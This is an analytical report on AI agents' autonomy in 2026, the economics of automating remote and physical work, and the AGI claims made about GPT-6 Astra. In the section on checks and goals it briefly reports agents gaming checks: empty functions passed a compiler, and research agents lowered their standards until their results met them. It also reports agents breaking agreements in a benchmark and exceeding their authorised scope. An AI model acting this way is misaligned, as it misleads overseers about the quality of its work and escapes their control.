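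Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw similar failures. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. But it found a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes.

The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team, which includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. They published the reviews so that others can check their reading. The agents' own AI reviewers never accepted either paper in about 15 rounds of revision, so human prejudice is less likely to explain the rejections.

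OpenAI's figures cover far more work in less detail. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Yet over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

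That share is only a rough guide to how much help the agents needed. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the Remote Labor Index shows how far an automated judge can overrate new models. However, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A researcher who is already watching may also step in when the agent doesn't need help, either to save time or because they have changed their mind.

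Very little of what OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities. The company's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions, something neither the intern nor Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to do.

### Checks, goals and corrections

The cases differ in whether a program could check the result, whether someone had set the goal in advance, and who corrected the agents when they went wrong.

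| Case | Automatic check of success | Goal | Who corrected course | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | None reliable | Fixed by a client's brief | A second agent | 15.8% of projects acceptable |
| Vending-Bench, July 2026 | Yes, the balance | Fixed: make money | Nobody | $11,182 for the best model, with broken agreements |
| Project Vend, December 2025 | Partial, through profits | Fixed, but customers kept making new proposals | Staff | Few weeks with a loss |
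| Bun port, May 2026 | Yes, a large test suite | Fixed: behave like the old version | Sumner and reviewing agents | Finished, with 19 known regressions |
| Two research papers, 2026 | None | Question fixed, form of the answer open | AI reviewers | Both rejected |
| OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks, 2026 | For some tasks | Set by a researcher | Researchers | Over half of the successes involved human intervention |

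Automatic checking explains much of the difference between the port and the papers, because feedback helped far more when it showed the agents what to repair. When one of Bun's tests failed, the agents knew which behaviour was wrong and could tell at once whether a change had fixed it. The research agents had AI reviewers, who pointed out many of the faults that human experts found later, such as hand-picked examples. But the agents couldn't learn from a complaint about hand-picked examples what a better study would look like, and they usually responded by adding caveats or claiming less.

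Agents have also scored well on a check without doing what its designer presumably wanted. Bun's compiler accepted the empty functions, and in Vending-Bench the balance rose however the agent earned the money. Sumner could correct the problem in Bun because he also had a stricter check, the test suite, and was reading the output himself.

A fixed goal is not enough for an agent to succeed. Every project in the Remote Labor Index has a detailed brief, and the best agent still failed about 84% of them, often because it couldn't use the software well enough or produce work of professional quality. A fixed goal seems to help most when it also settles the smaller decisions. The old version of Bun settled almost every question about what the new one should do. The research agents had a fixed question but had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and they lowered their standard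 until their results met it.

The effect of human correction is the hardest to separate from the agents' own ability. The port, the real shop and OpenAI's research all depended on people noticing when something was going wrong. The port is closest to Level 4 on Morris and colleagues' scale of autonomy, where AI drives the work and a human guides it. AI agents also exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, so autonomy involves reliability as well as ability.

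Other differences may matter as much as these three. The port used Fable 5 and cost about $165,000. The research agents had $3,000 each and used Opus 4.8, which completed about half as many freelance projects as Fable 5. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic limits its abilities in advanced AI research. Companies are also more likely to publish an account of a translation that worked than of one they abandoned.

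Two experiments would separate these explanations better than more cases of the same kind. One would repeat the Bun port with the same model, tests and budget, but no supervision. The other would repeat the research projects with a scientist available to answer one question a day. If the port still succeeded and the papers still failed, the test suite would matter more than Sumner's supervision. If one answer a day were enough to produce a publishable paper, the agents would have been missing judgement at a few decisive moments, which a company could supply cheaply.

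## Whether AI confined to computers would transform the economy

The agents that did freelance projects and translated Bun worked entirely on computers. If AI could do every job of that kind but no physical work, such as loading a lorry, the effect on the economy would depend on how much work people do on computers and how much use everyone else could make of the extra output.

### How much work needs no body

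The best-known estimate of how many jobs can be done from home dates from the first months of the Covid pandemic. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) sorted American occupations using surveys of working conditions, such as whether people worked outdoors every day, how often they dealt with violent people and how often they used email. They concluded that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home. Those jobs account for 46% of wages, so they pay about 45% more on average than other jobs.

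For Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett had GPT-4o label every task in a government database of occupations, and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. This is similar to the share of jobs that can be done remotely, but the two are not interchangeable, because most jobs mix remote tasks with others. An estate agent, for example, can write advertisements at home but has to show houses in person. The five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three were all remote in only 18%.

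Barnett suspects that the difference comes from what each study was for. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know which jobs could continue in a pandemic, when patients put up with seeing a doctor by video. He wanted to know which tasks an AI agent with a computer might soon take over. Dingel and Neiman themselves regard 37% as an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*

Karpathy's guess that 10% to 20% of the economy is pure knowledge work is much lower than either headline figure. It is close to Barnett's 13% and 18%, perhaps because all three are for fully remote jobs. Stanford growth economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a higher figure in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Labour receives two thirds of GDP, and they suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, which comes to a third of GDP. Dingel and Neiman's wage figure gives nearly the same share, since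 46% of two thirds is 31%.

| Source | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman | US jobs that people can do entirely from home | 37% |
| Dingel and Neiman | US wages paid in those jobs | 46% |
| Epoch AI | Job tasks that people can do remotely | 34% |
| Epoch AI | Occupations whose five most important tasks are all remote | 13% |
| Karpathy | Pure knowledge work in the economy (a guess) | 10–20% |
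| Jones and Tonetti | Cognitive labour in GDP (an assumption) | 33% |

None of these figures measures what AI can do. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* points out that Barnett treats remote tasks as largely the same as automatable ones. Patients may still want a human therapist even when they meet by video, and a self-service till can do much of a cashier's job even though a cashier can't work from home. The figures also cover only the United States. When Dingel and Neiman applied their method to 85 other countries, they found that people in poorer countries could do a smaller share of jobs from home, so AI without robots would have less work to take over there.

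### A model of the bottleneck

AI that could do a third of the work would not necessarily produce a third of the output. Dingel and Neiman warned in CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?* that jobs people can do at home probably complement jobs they can't. For example, an architect who designs ten times as many houses adds little to the housing supply if the number of builders stays the same.

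Economists often represent this with a formula in which output *Y* depends on cognitive work *C* and physical work *P*:

*Y* = (*a*·*C*^*r* + (1 − *a*)·*P*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

Both kinds of work start at 1, so output does too. The number *a* is the initial share of cognitive work, here 1/3, and *r* sets how easily one kind can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − *r*). An input that becomes abundant earns a shrinking share of income if σ is below 1 and a growing share if σ is above 1.

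If *r* = −1, σ is 0.5 and the formula becomes *Y* = 1/((1/3)/*C* + (2/3)/*P*). If AI multiplies cognitive work by ten and physical work stays the same, output is 1/(0.033 + 0.667), or 1.43 times its old level. With unlimited cognitive work, the first term disappears and output reaches 1.5 times its old level. A tenfold increase therefore brings most of the possible gain.

Displaced workers could raise that ceiling. If a third of all workers did cognitive jobs and all of them moved to physical work, the physical workforce would grow by half. *P* would be 1.5 and the ceiling would be 2.25. This assumes that the displaced workers are as productive as existing physical workers and that there are enough tools for everyone.

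| σ | Ten times the cognitive work | Unlimited cognitive work | Unlimited, with displaced workers in physical jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.80 | 3.38 | 5.06 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 2.15 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

In the last row the formula becomes *Y* = *C*^(1/3)·*P*^(2/3), the Cobb–Douglas function. Output can then grow without limit, but a tenfold rise takes a thousandfold rise in cognitive work.

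People would certainly notice if AI brought the economy to even the lower ceilings within a decade. At 2% growth a year, an economy takes about 20 years to become 1.5 times as large and about 41 years to become 2.25 times as large. Growth would then slow again, however, which fits poorly with the definition of transformative AI as comparable to the industrial revolution.

### Weak links and the pandemic

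Charles Jones compares tasks to links in a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. He and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3. On that assumption, AI that did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity would raise GDP by only 18% (their formula gives 19%). Software makes up about 2% of GDP, and infinite productivity in software alone would add less than 1%.

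Jones and Tonetti support their low σ with estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital. One review of many studies puts this elasticity at 0.3, and more recent papers put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits because the estimates also include the effect of firms handing more tasks to machines. They also cite the history of computers. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. This fits a σ below 1, since an input's share of income then falls as the input gets cheaper.

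Barnett believes that σ is much higher. He regards 0.5, a value economists use for food and other goods, as a pessimistic lower limit. His main evidence is that during the pandemic, about a third of American workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Fitting the formula to data from that period gave him a σ of 12.9, which he says to take with "a huge grain of salt". He also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. Most were between 1 and 3, and the reviewers thought the true value might be closer to 4.

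He then supposes that AI supplies 100 to 1,000 times as much remote labour and that half of the displaced workers move to other jobs. GDP roughly doubles if σ is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if σ is 10, which he considers more likely.

The pandemic is weak evidence for such a high value. Most people who went home kept doing the same cognitive work, while nurses, farmhands and warehouse staff kept doing their physical work, so the pandemic didn't test whether more of the first could make up for less of the second. Barnett accepts that GDP may have fallen only mildly because people could always have done many tasks remotely. He answers that AI would then have more tasks to take over, so its effect would still be large. The effect would be larger, but output would still have a limit. With *a* at 0.6 and *r* at −1, unlimited cognitive work raises output 2.5-fold, far less than tenfold. The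 comparison with skilled labour is weak for a different reason, which is that workers with degrees include surgeons and dentists, who work with their hands.

Jones and Tonetti's evidence doesn't fit the question exactly either. Replacing labour with capital is different from replacing physical work with cognitive work, and the falling share of computers comes from decades when computers could do only parts of most cognitive jobs. Substitution also gets easier when people have time to change their habits. For example, a company that flies engineers out to inspect a pump could eventually install sensors and diagnose it from the office. The low values therefore seem more plausible for the first few years than for the long run.

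### From one-time gains to faster growth

A ceiling on output matters less if AI keeps improving the machines that do the physical work. Jones and Tonetti also model this process, in which automation helps people produce ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. In the version based on American business since 1950, growth rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had not accelerated.

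In the faster version, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The infinite incomes are best read as the point where the model stops being useful. Jones and Tonetti call the draft preliminary, and its figures seem to have changed, since Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) quotes 13% growth in 2040 for the fastest case. The blog's author expects at least 30%, mostly because he thinks automation will come earlier.

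The faster version, however, assumes rapid progress in robotics, with machines getting better at physical tasks at the pace of computer chips, so it isn't a forecast for AI confined to computers. The 18% gain is their closest estimate for an economy without that progress.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he still expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era. He also thinks that weak links could make AI's dangers arrive sooner, even as they delay its benefits. An attacker using AI to hack the financial system would need to break only one link to harm everyone who relies on the system. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey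 (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

Many AI researchers and executives expect the largest gains to come from research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute this in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue that most of what researchers do isn't pure reasoning. It also requires them to act on their own initiative, handle many kinds of input and stay coherent over a long project. An AI that could do the whole job could therefore do most other jobs as well, and companies would create more value by using it throughout the economy. They add that research and development accounted for only about 20% of past growth in labour productivity, according to a summary in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*

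If Erdil and Barnett are right, a brilliant AI scientist in a data centre would not be enough to transform the economy, and the gains would depend on AI doing ordinary work, much of which is physical. Their 20% is a poor guide to the future, though, because no country has ever multiplied its number of researchers by a hundred within a few years. The two also differ from Jones. Barnett thinks that automating remote work alone would at least double GDP. Erdil mainly doubts that it will happen soon. About two years after ChatGPT's release, he discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast why fully automating remote work might take another 30 years, and stressed that he meant "literally everything" people can do remotely. His colleague Tamay Besiroglu would have shortened Erdil's forecasts by about five years, or 20%.

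### AI that directs human hands

The bottleneck model assumes that physical work stays fixed while cognitive work grows. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) think that AI would make physical work grow too, even before good robots exist, by directing human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and give advice in real time. AI could also redesign a whole factory's process and coordinate thousands of people on one project.

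Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors. The best manual workers are roughly twice as productive as the average one, so good advice might double output per worker. The best-run firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. People who lose cognitive jobs and take up manual ones might double the manual workforce. The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

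The last factor looks too high for the United States. If 37% of workers changed to physical jobs, the number of physical workers would grow about 1.6-fold. Correcting this alone would make little difference to the total, but the other two factors overlap. Some firms are more productive because they employ better workers, and others because they own better equipment, which advice can't supply. More importantly, these factors come from differences between existing workers and firms, not from trials in which AI directed anyone. The language models of 2025 steered a butter-delivering robot much worse than people did.

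A far smaller gain would still matter. In the model with σ = 0.5 and unlimited cognitive work, doubling the productivity of physical workers raises the ceiling from 1.5 to 3, or from 2.25 to 4.5 if displaced workers join them. A warehouse company could test the idea cheaply by giving half of its teams an AI supervisor and comparing their output with that of the other teams after a few months. It would also learn whether people accept being watched all day. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that workers might lose some of their freedom in exchange for the extra output.

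### How fast robots could multiply

In the next stage of Davidson and Hadshar's account, robots build the factories that build more robots. Physical labour then compounds like an invested sum, in what they call an industrial explosion. They use two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would initially take to double.

One measure is how quickly today's factories could reproduce themselves, which Davidson and Hadshar estimate at about a year. The physical capital of American manufacturing is worth about twice the value that manufacturing adds in a year, so if all that value were new equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Labour accounts for roughly half the cost of new equipment, so two years is too short, but running factories day and night and having AI manage them would speed up the doubling.

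The other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns around $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. New factories add cost and take time to build, so this estimate also comes to about a year. Both estimates come from a self-described rough research note, whose appendix ends with the vaguer estimate of "a few years". The most recent doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years.

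Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses more detailed data from government tables, which record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. Binder uses these to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. If it reinvested everything it made, its output would double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take 20 months. Today people consume about four fifths, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment because there would be no workers to run extra factories.

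This describes an economy that is already automated. Binder expects a slower start because robots and the machine tools needed to make them would be scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again. Robot production would reach tens of millions a year within a few years.

The doubling time matters because there are so few robots now. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had been made by May 2025. Going from 100,000 to a billion takes just over 13 doublings, or about 13 years at one doubling a year and 27 years at one every two years. Growth could speed up as manufacturers learn from experience. If the doubling time starts at a year and halves after every three doublings, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest based on the record of the whole economy, reaching a billion robots would take less than six years.

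They think doublings could eventually take days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss doubling every week. The animals prove that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but not that engineers could build a factory that does, since the factory would have to make steel and animals don't.

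### Where the estimates part

Binder's most important assumption is that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots. He argues that some of those jobs require the same abilities, including spatial reasoning, real-time control and continual learning. If he is right, AI would be confined to computers only briefly. People have controlled machines remotely since the 1940s to handle radioactive material, and the teleoperation results from robot arms support his view that control is usually the missing part. But his argument is about an AI that can do all remote work, and he says current systems are not close to that. A system could score well on a cognitive battery without being able to do every remote job, and so far such scores have been a poor guide to how well a model controls a robot.

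Jones and Binder also measure different things. Binder counts physical output and deliberately doesn't convert it into GDP. Suppose that half of all spending goes on manufactured goods and half on personal care that only people provide, with σ at 0.5. If the production of goods rises a thousandfold, total output under the formula only doubles, because people value extra goods very little once they have so many. An industrial explosion and modest GDP growth could therefore happen in the same decade. Binder's measure is more useful for judging military power or the number of houses, while GDP is better for judging how much better off people would be.

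Two estimates also appear to conflict for an economy in which people still have to do one task in 20. Jones and Tonetti's formula, with σ at 0.3, gives a gain of about 3.6-fold from unlimited automation of the other tasks, whereas Binder says that production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The estimates differ mainly in what happens to the people whose tasks are automated. The formula leaves the amount of work on the remaining tasks unchanged, while Binder moves everyone to those tasks, so each has 20 times as many workers. Production could then grow 20-fold even if tasks can't replace each other at all, provided that everyone can do the tasks that machines can't. Moving people helps much less when AI has no body, because moving them out of cognitive work increases the physical workforce by only about half.

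Marco Wang of the market-research company Interact Analysis reports that manufacturers made more than 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024. That is a tenfold rise, but production started from almost nothing, and human workers built the robots. About 10% of the robots went into real-world use, and most of the others were used for research, data collection or entertainment. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, expect "nearly unlimited demand" if robots become able to do most manual tasks at a fraction of a worker's cost. Factory capacity and the supply of parts would then limit production, because robots cannot be copied like software.

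In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces a worker paid $30 an hour and pays for itself in six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar get five months from a similar hourly value and a price more than three times as high. Yet Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly slow growth, because they make up a small part of everything an automated economy has to build. Raw materials matter little for the same reason, although giving up fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years. The critical step is making a robot that needs no human help, which lower prices don't achieve.

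### The pace of physical experiments

Research on better robots includes physical work. Suppose a team needs 12 months to develop a new robot hand, with eight months for design and software and four for building and testing prototypes. If AI did the design and software work instantly, the next hand would still take four months. Even a more intelligent AI would make the team only three times as fast unless it also shortened the building and testing.

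AI could shorten the project in several ways. It might choose experiments so well that the team needed only half as many, which would bring the project down to two months. Simulation could replace some tests, though simulators are least reliable when objects touch, and a hand works by touching objects. The team could also test ten designs at once, but it would need ten times as much equipment, plus people or robots to run it.

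Davidson and Hadshar accept part of this. They expect some kinds of technology to speed up only after the industrial explosion has begun, because researchers will lack the physical infrastructure for experiments until then. They also estimate that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, and AI algorithms every year or less. Slow experiments would therefore weaken their forecast that doubling times will keep shrinking. They would affect Binder's calculation much less, because it uses 2017 production methods and assumes no new technology beyond the AI itself.

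### What the data of 2026 can show

In February 2026, Jack Dorsey announced that his company Block would cut its workforce from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, saying that AI tools meant it needed fewer people. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) notes that Block was not the first company to say so. If Block went on to produce as much as before, its output per worker would rise by more than two thirds. But companies can have other reasons for cutting jobs, and may prefer to credit AI than admit they hired too many people. One company's plans also don't show what happens to employment across the economy.

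Job losses alone do not make an economy larger. In the bottleneck model, the gain from 1.5 to 2.25 comes entirely from displaced workers taking physical jobs. It would be most informative to know how many of Block's former employees were working a year later, and in what jobs.

Measures of AI use have a similar limitation. Binder notes that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent workdays to each human workday, its researchers would have more than four times as much cognitive labour as before, but only if an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's. Jones's weak links can also exist within cognitive work, wherever agents depend on people's decisions.

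National output data can't yet settle the argument about substitution, because different values of σ imply almost the same output when cognitive work increases only slightly. If AI adds 10% to the economy's cognitive work, output rises by 3.0% with σ at 0.3 and by 3.3% with σ at 10. National statistics aren't precise enough to separate that difference from the effects of other causes of growth. The predictions differ substantially only once cognitive work has multiplied several times over. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulations, the paths of growth are also indistinguishable for the next 75 years, whether people eventually automate every task or get stuck on the last 3%.

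Today's slow growth therefore neither refutes nor confirms the forecasts of Davidson, Hadshar and Binder, which start from AI that can do all cognitive work. Forecasts based on today's abilities have their own problem. Binder's example is a prominent estimate that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over ten years. In his view, that figure essentially assumes the technology stays as it was in 2023.

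Economists could gauge substitution sooner from spending than from total output. As AI makes tasks such as translation or programming cheaper, they could track the share of income that people and companies spend on that work, whether a person or a machine does it. If the share falls, as it did for computers after 2000, σ is probably below 1 and physical work will hold the economy back. If the share rises while the price keeps falling, Barnett's higher values for σ become more credible. For robot production, the equivalent measure is the human working hours that go into each new robot, including its parts. The industrial explosion requires those hours to fall towards zero. If production rose rapidly while hours per robot stayed constant, companies would only be hiring more people.

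## Whether the AGI declarations of 2026 are premature or misleading

Forecasts of an industrial explosion start from AI that can do all cognitive work. In September 2026, two executives said or strongly suggested that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra was already artificial general intelligence.

An AGI declaration is premature if the system fails the definition the speaker is using. It is misleading if the system meets a narrow definition but listeners credit it with abilities or effects that the definition doesn't cover. Suppose a company defines AGI as AI that beats the median adult in a two-hour written exam, and its model does so. The announcement would not be premature, but it would mislead a hospital manager who read it and stopped recruiting nurses. The company could correct this only by stating its claim more clearly, whereas better test results could resolve a premature declaration.

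### What Brockman and Huang said

In his first statement, OpenAI's president and co-founder Greg Brockman said that "we're into the AGI era now", and that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He was speaking in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the company announced Astra. He was answering a question about whether AI would become uncontrollable, and his main point was that safety and security were becoming the bottleneck in development. He also said that OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would recognise, and that this hadn't happened.

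"For me personally, I do think we're there," Greg Brockman said at a press briefing on 3 September, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. But he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios quoted in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

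Accounts differ on whether OpenAI declared AGI. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* says it did, while Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, says it made no official declaration. OpenAI's own statements support Bauschard. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by calling Astra the world's most intelligent and best-aligned model and listing its scores, without calling it AGI. When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with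 Astra model release*.

Brockman stated a personal belief, and OpenAI made no formal declaration. Few people outside the company are likely to notice the difference, because he was its president and was speaking at its launch event.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was blunter, writing "AGI has arrived" in a post on X on 6 September. In the post, quoted in the Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, he also congratulated OpenAI, noted that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, and added that 400,000 more were coming online. It was his second such declaration of the year, and the first had cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Shortly before the second, he had also said that the term was effectively meaningless, according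 to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*.

Huang declared AGI twice on different grounds and never said what would have proved him wrong. This is a greater problem than his interest in selling processors, which doesn't make his claim false.

### The missing definition

A week after the launch, both statements were examined by the AGI Society, a research organisation with its own conference and journal. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Judging whether the declarations were premature therefore requires a definition from another source.

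Brockman had come close to giving one earlier in 2026. In an interview summarised in StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he predicted AGI within a couple of years, and expected it to remain uneven but be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. At Astra's launch, he likewise presented the model's ability to use a computer as a possible start of the AGI era (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He told Stratechery that OpenAI had wanted since 2015 to train an AI on screen pixels, keyboard and mouse so that it could help with any task. He explained that many programs offer no other way for an AI to control them.

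This definition excludes physical tasks and doesn't mention how long a task may last. Even so, Astra's published results fall short of the "almost any" task it requires. According to OpenAI's figures, Astra succeeded at 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, and took about 40 minutes per task. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores don't settle the matter, because benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that current systems often fail, and Astra's success rate on everyday office work could be higher. But Brockman's belief was probably premature by the standard he had used.

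### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Much of the excitement about Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize. It puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions. The system has to explore, work out what the goal is and how the environment behaves, and then plan its actions.

ARC Prize gave Astra two scores on this benchmark, using different harnesses (the software that connects a model to the test). Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Bauschard explains that the adapter also condenses long interactions, so that the model can continue learning without losing its place.

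The standard harness is better for comparing models. Astra scored 62.7% on it, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (Forlini gives Astra's score as 66%, but 62.7% is ARC Prize's own figure.) The adapter gives a better idea of what Astra can do with software designed for it. Making a person forget their earlier reasoning after every move would be an odd way to test their ability to learn a puzzle.

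The 37-point gap also shows how much Astra depends on keeping a record of its earlier thinking, even in puzzles. A three-week project would produce a far longer record, so the 99.9% doesn't show that the same method would work there.

Astra also learned efficiently, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. That is strong evidence against the view that AI can only repeat what it saw in training, but ARC Prize still wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of AGI, the ability to reason about new problems and adapt efficiently. He doubts there will ever be a single test for all of AGI. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, sees invention as the main remaining gap. Astra can pursue a goal in an unfamiliar environment, but nobody has shown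 that it can come up with new concepts or research programmes. ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test that ability.

### Astra against the definitions

The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game. For both that game and the Lovelace test, it lists "Prior GPT evidence" for Astra, meaning that the evidence comes from earlier models. The Lovelace test requires a system to create something that its designers can't explain from its design.

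Its list of proposed tests also includes Steve Wozniak's coffee test, the robot student test, Nils Nilsson's employment test and comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers. The results it describes for Astra come from areas such as reasoning, web browsing, software, cybersecurity and science, which need only a computer. It states that Astra has not been directly evaluated on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

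The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. Even if the proof is correct, it is not evidence of what Astra can do alone.

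The table below applies the main definitions of AGI to Astra. "Not met" means Astra cannot yet meet the definition, judging by published results or the kind of work the definition requires. "Untested" means the evidence is too incomplete to judge. The verdicts are judgements based on the evidence discussed here, and most are not the AGI Society's.

| Definition or test | Verdict for Astra | Does the verdict turn on physical or long tasks? |
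|---|---|---|
| Any system with broad language ability (Agüera y Arcas) | Met, as it was by earlier models | No |
| "Emerging AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Met, as it was by ChatGPT in 2023 | No |
| Olympiad and PhD-level performance in several fields (Chen and co-authors) | Met, if their view of earlier models is right | No |
| Almost any intellectual task on a computer (Brockman, earlier in 2026) | Not met, on published scores | No |
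| OpenAI's charter, counting all paid work | Not met | Physical |
| OpenAI's charter, counting only computer work | Untested | Long |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Untested, with no agreed list of tasks | No |
| A well-educated adult's mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Untested | No |
| The human median on ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Untested, with no finished battery | Possibly physical, through motor control |
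| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Untested as a set | Long, in part |
| One-month AGI (Ngo) | Untested | Long |
| Discovering general relativity from what people knew in 1910 (Hassabis) | Untested | Long |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Untested | Physical |

Jobs that people can do entirely from home account for 46% of American wages, so a system that excelled only at those would fall short of the charter's "most economically valuable work". If the charter covers only computer work, the obvious evidence would be a broad test of professional tasks. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI's test of economic work was missing from the launch materials. A broad test would also need to include long projects to show that Astra outperforms people at whole jobs.

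Eight of the 13 verdicts are "untested", and four of those eight depend at least partly on long tasks. Only the coffee test clearly depends on physical ability. Evaluators could therefore settle much of the dispute about Astra by giving it several projects that last for weeks, which would not require a robot.

They could also run the battery in *A Definition of AGI* on Astra, for which Hendrycks and colleagues have not published a score. People might still dispute the result because they disagree about what counts as memory. Brockman considers it a detail whether a system remembers by changing its weights or by writing notes, as long as it learns from users and adapts to them. Hendrycks and his co-authors see notes as a workaround for missing memory. An evaluator who shared Brockman's view might give Astra points for recalling something from its notes in a new session, but Hendrycks and his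 co-authors would not.

### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours, writing that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and calling the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". But Marcus found the model itself impressive in his first reaction to Astra, quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, and noted several reports that it was a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because Astra does some of its most impressive work by building explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he has long recommended.

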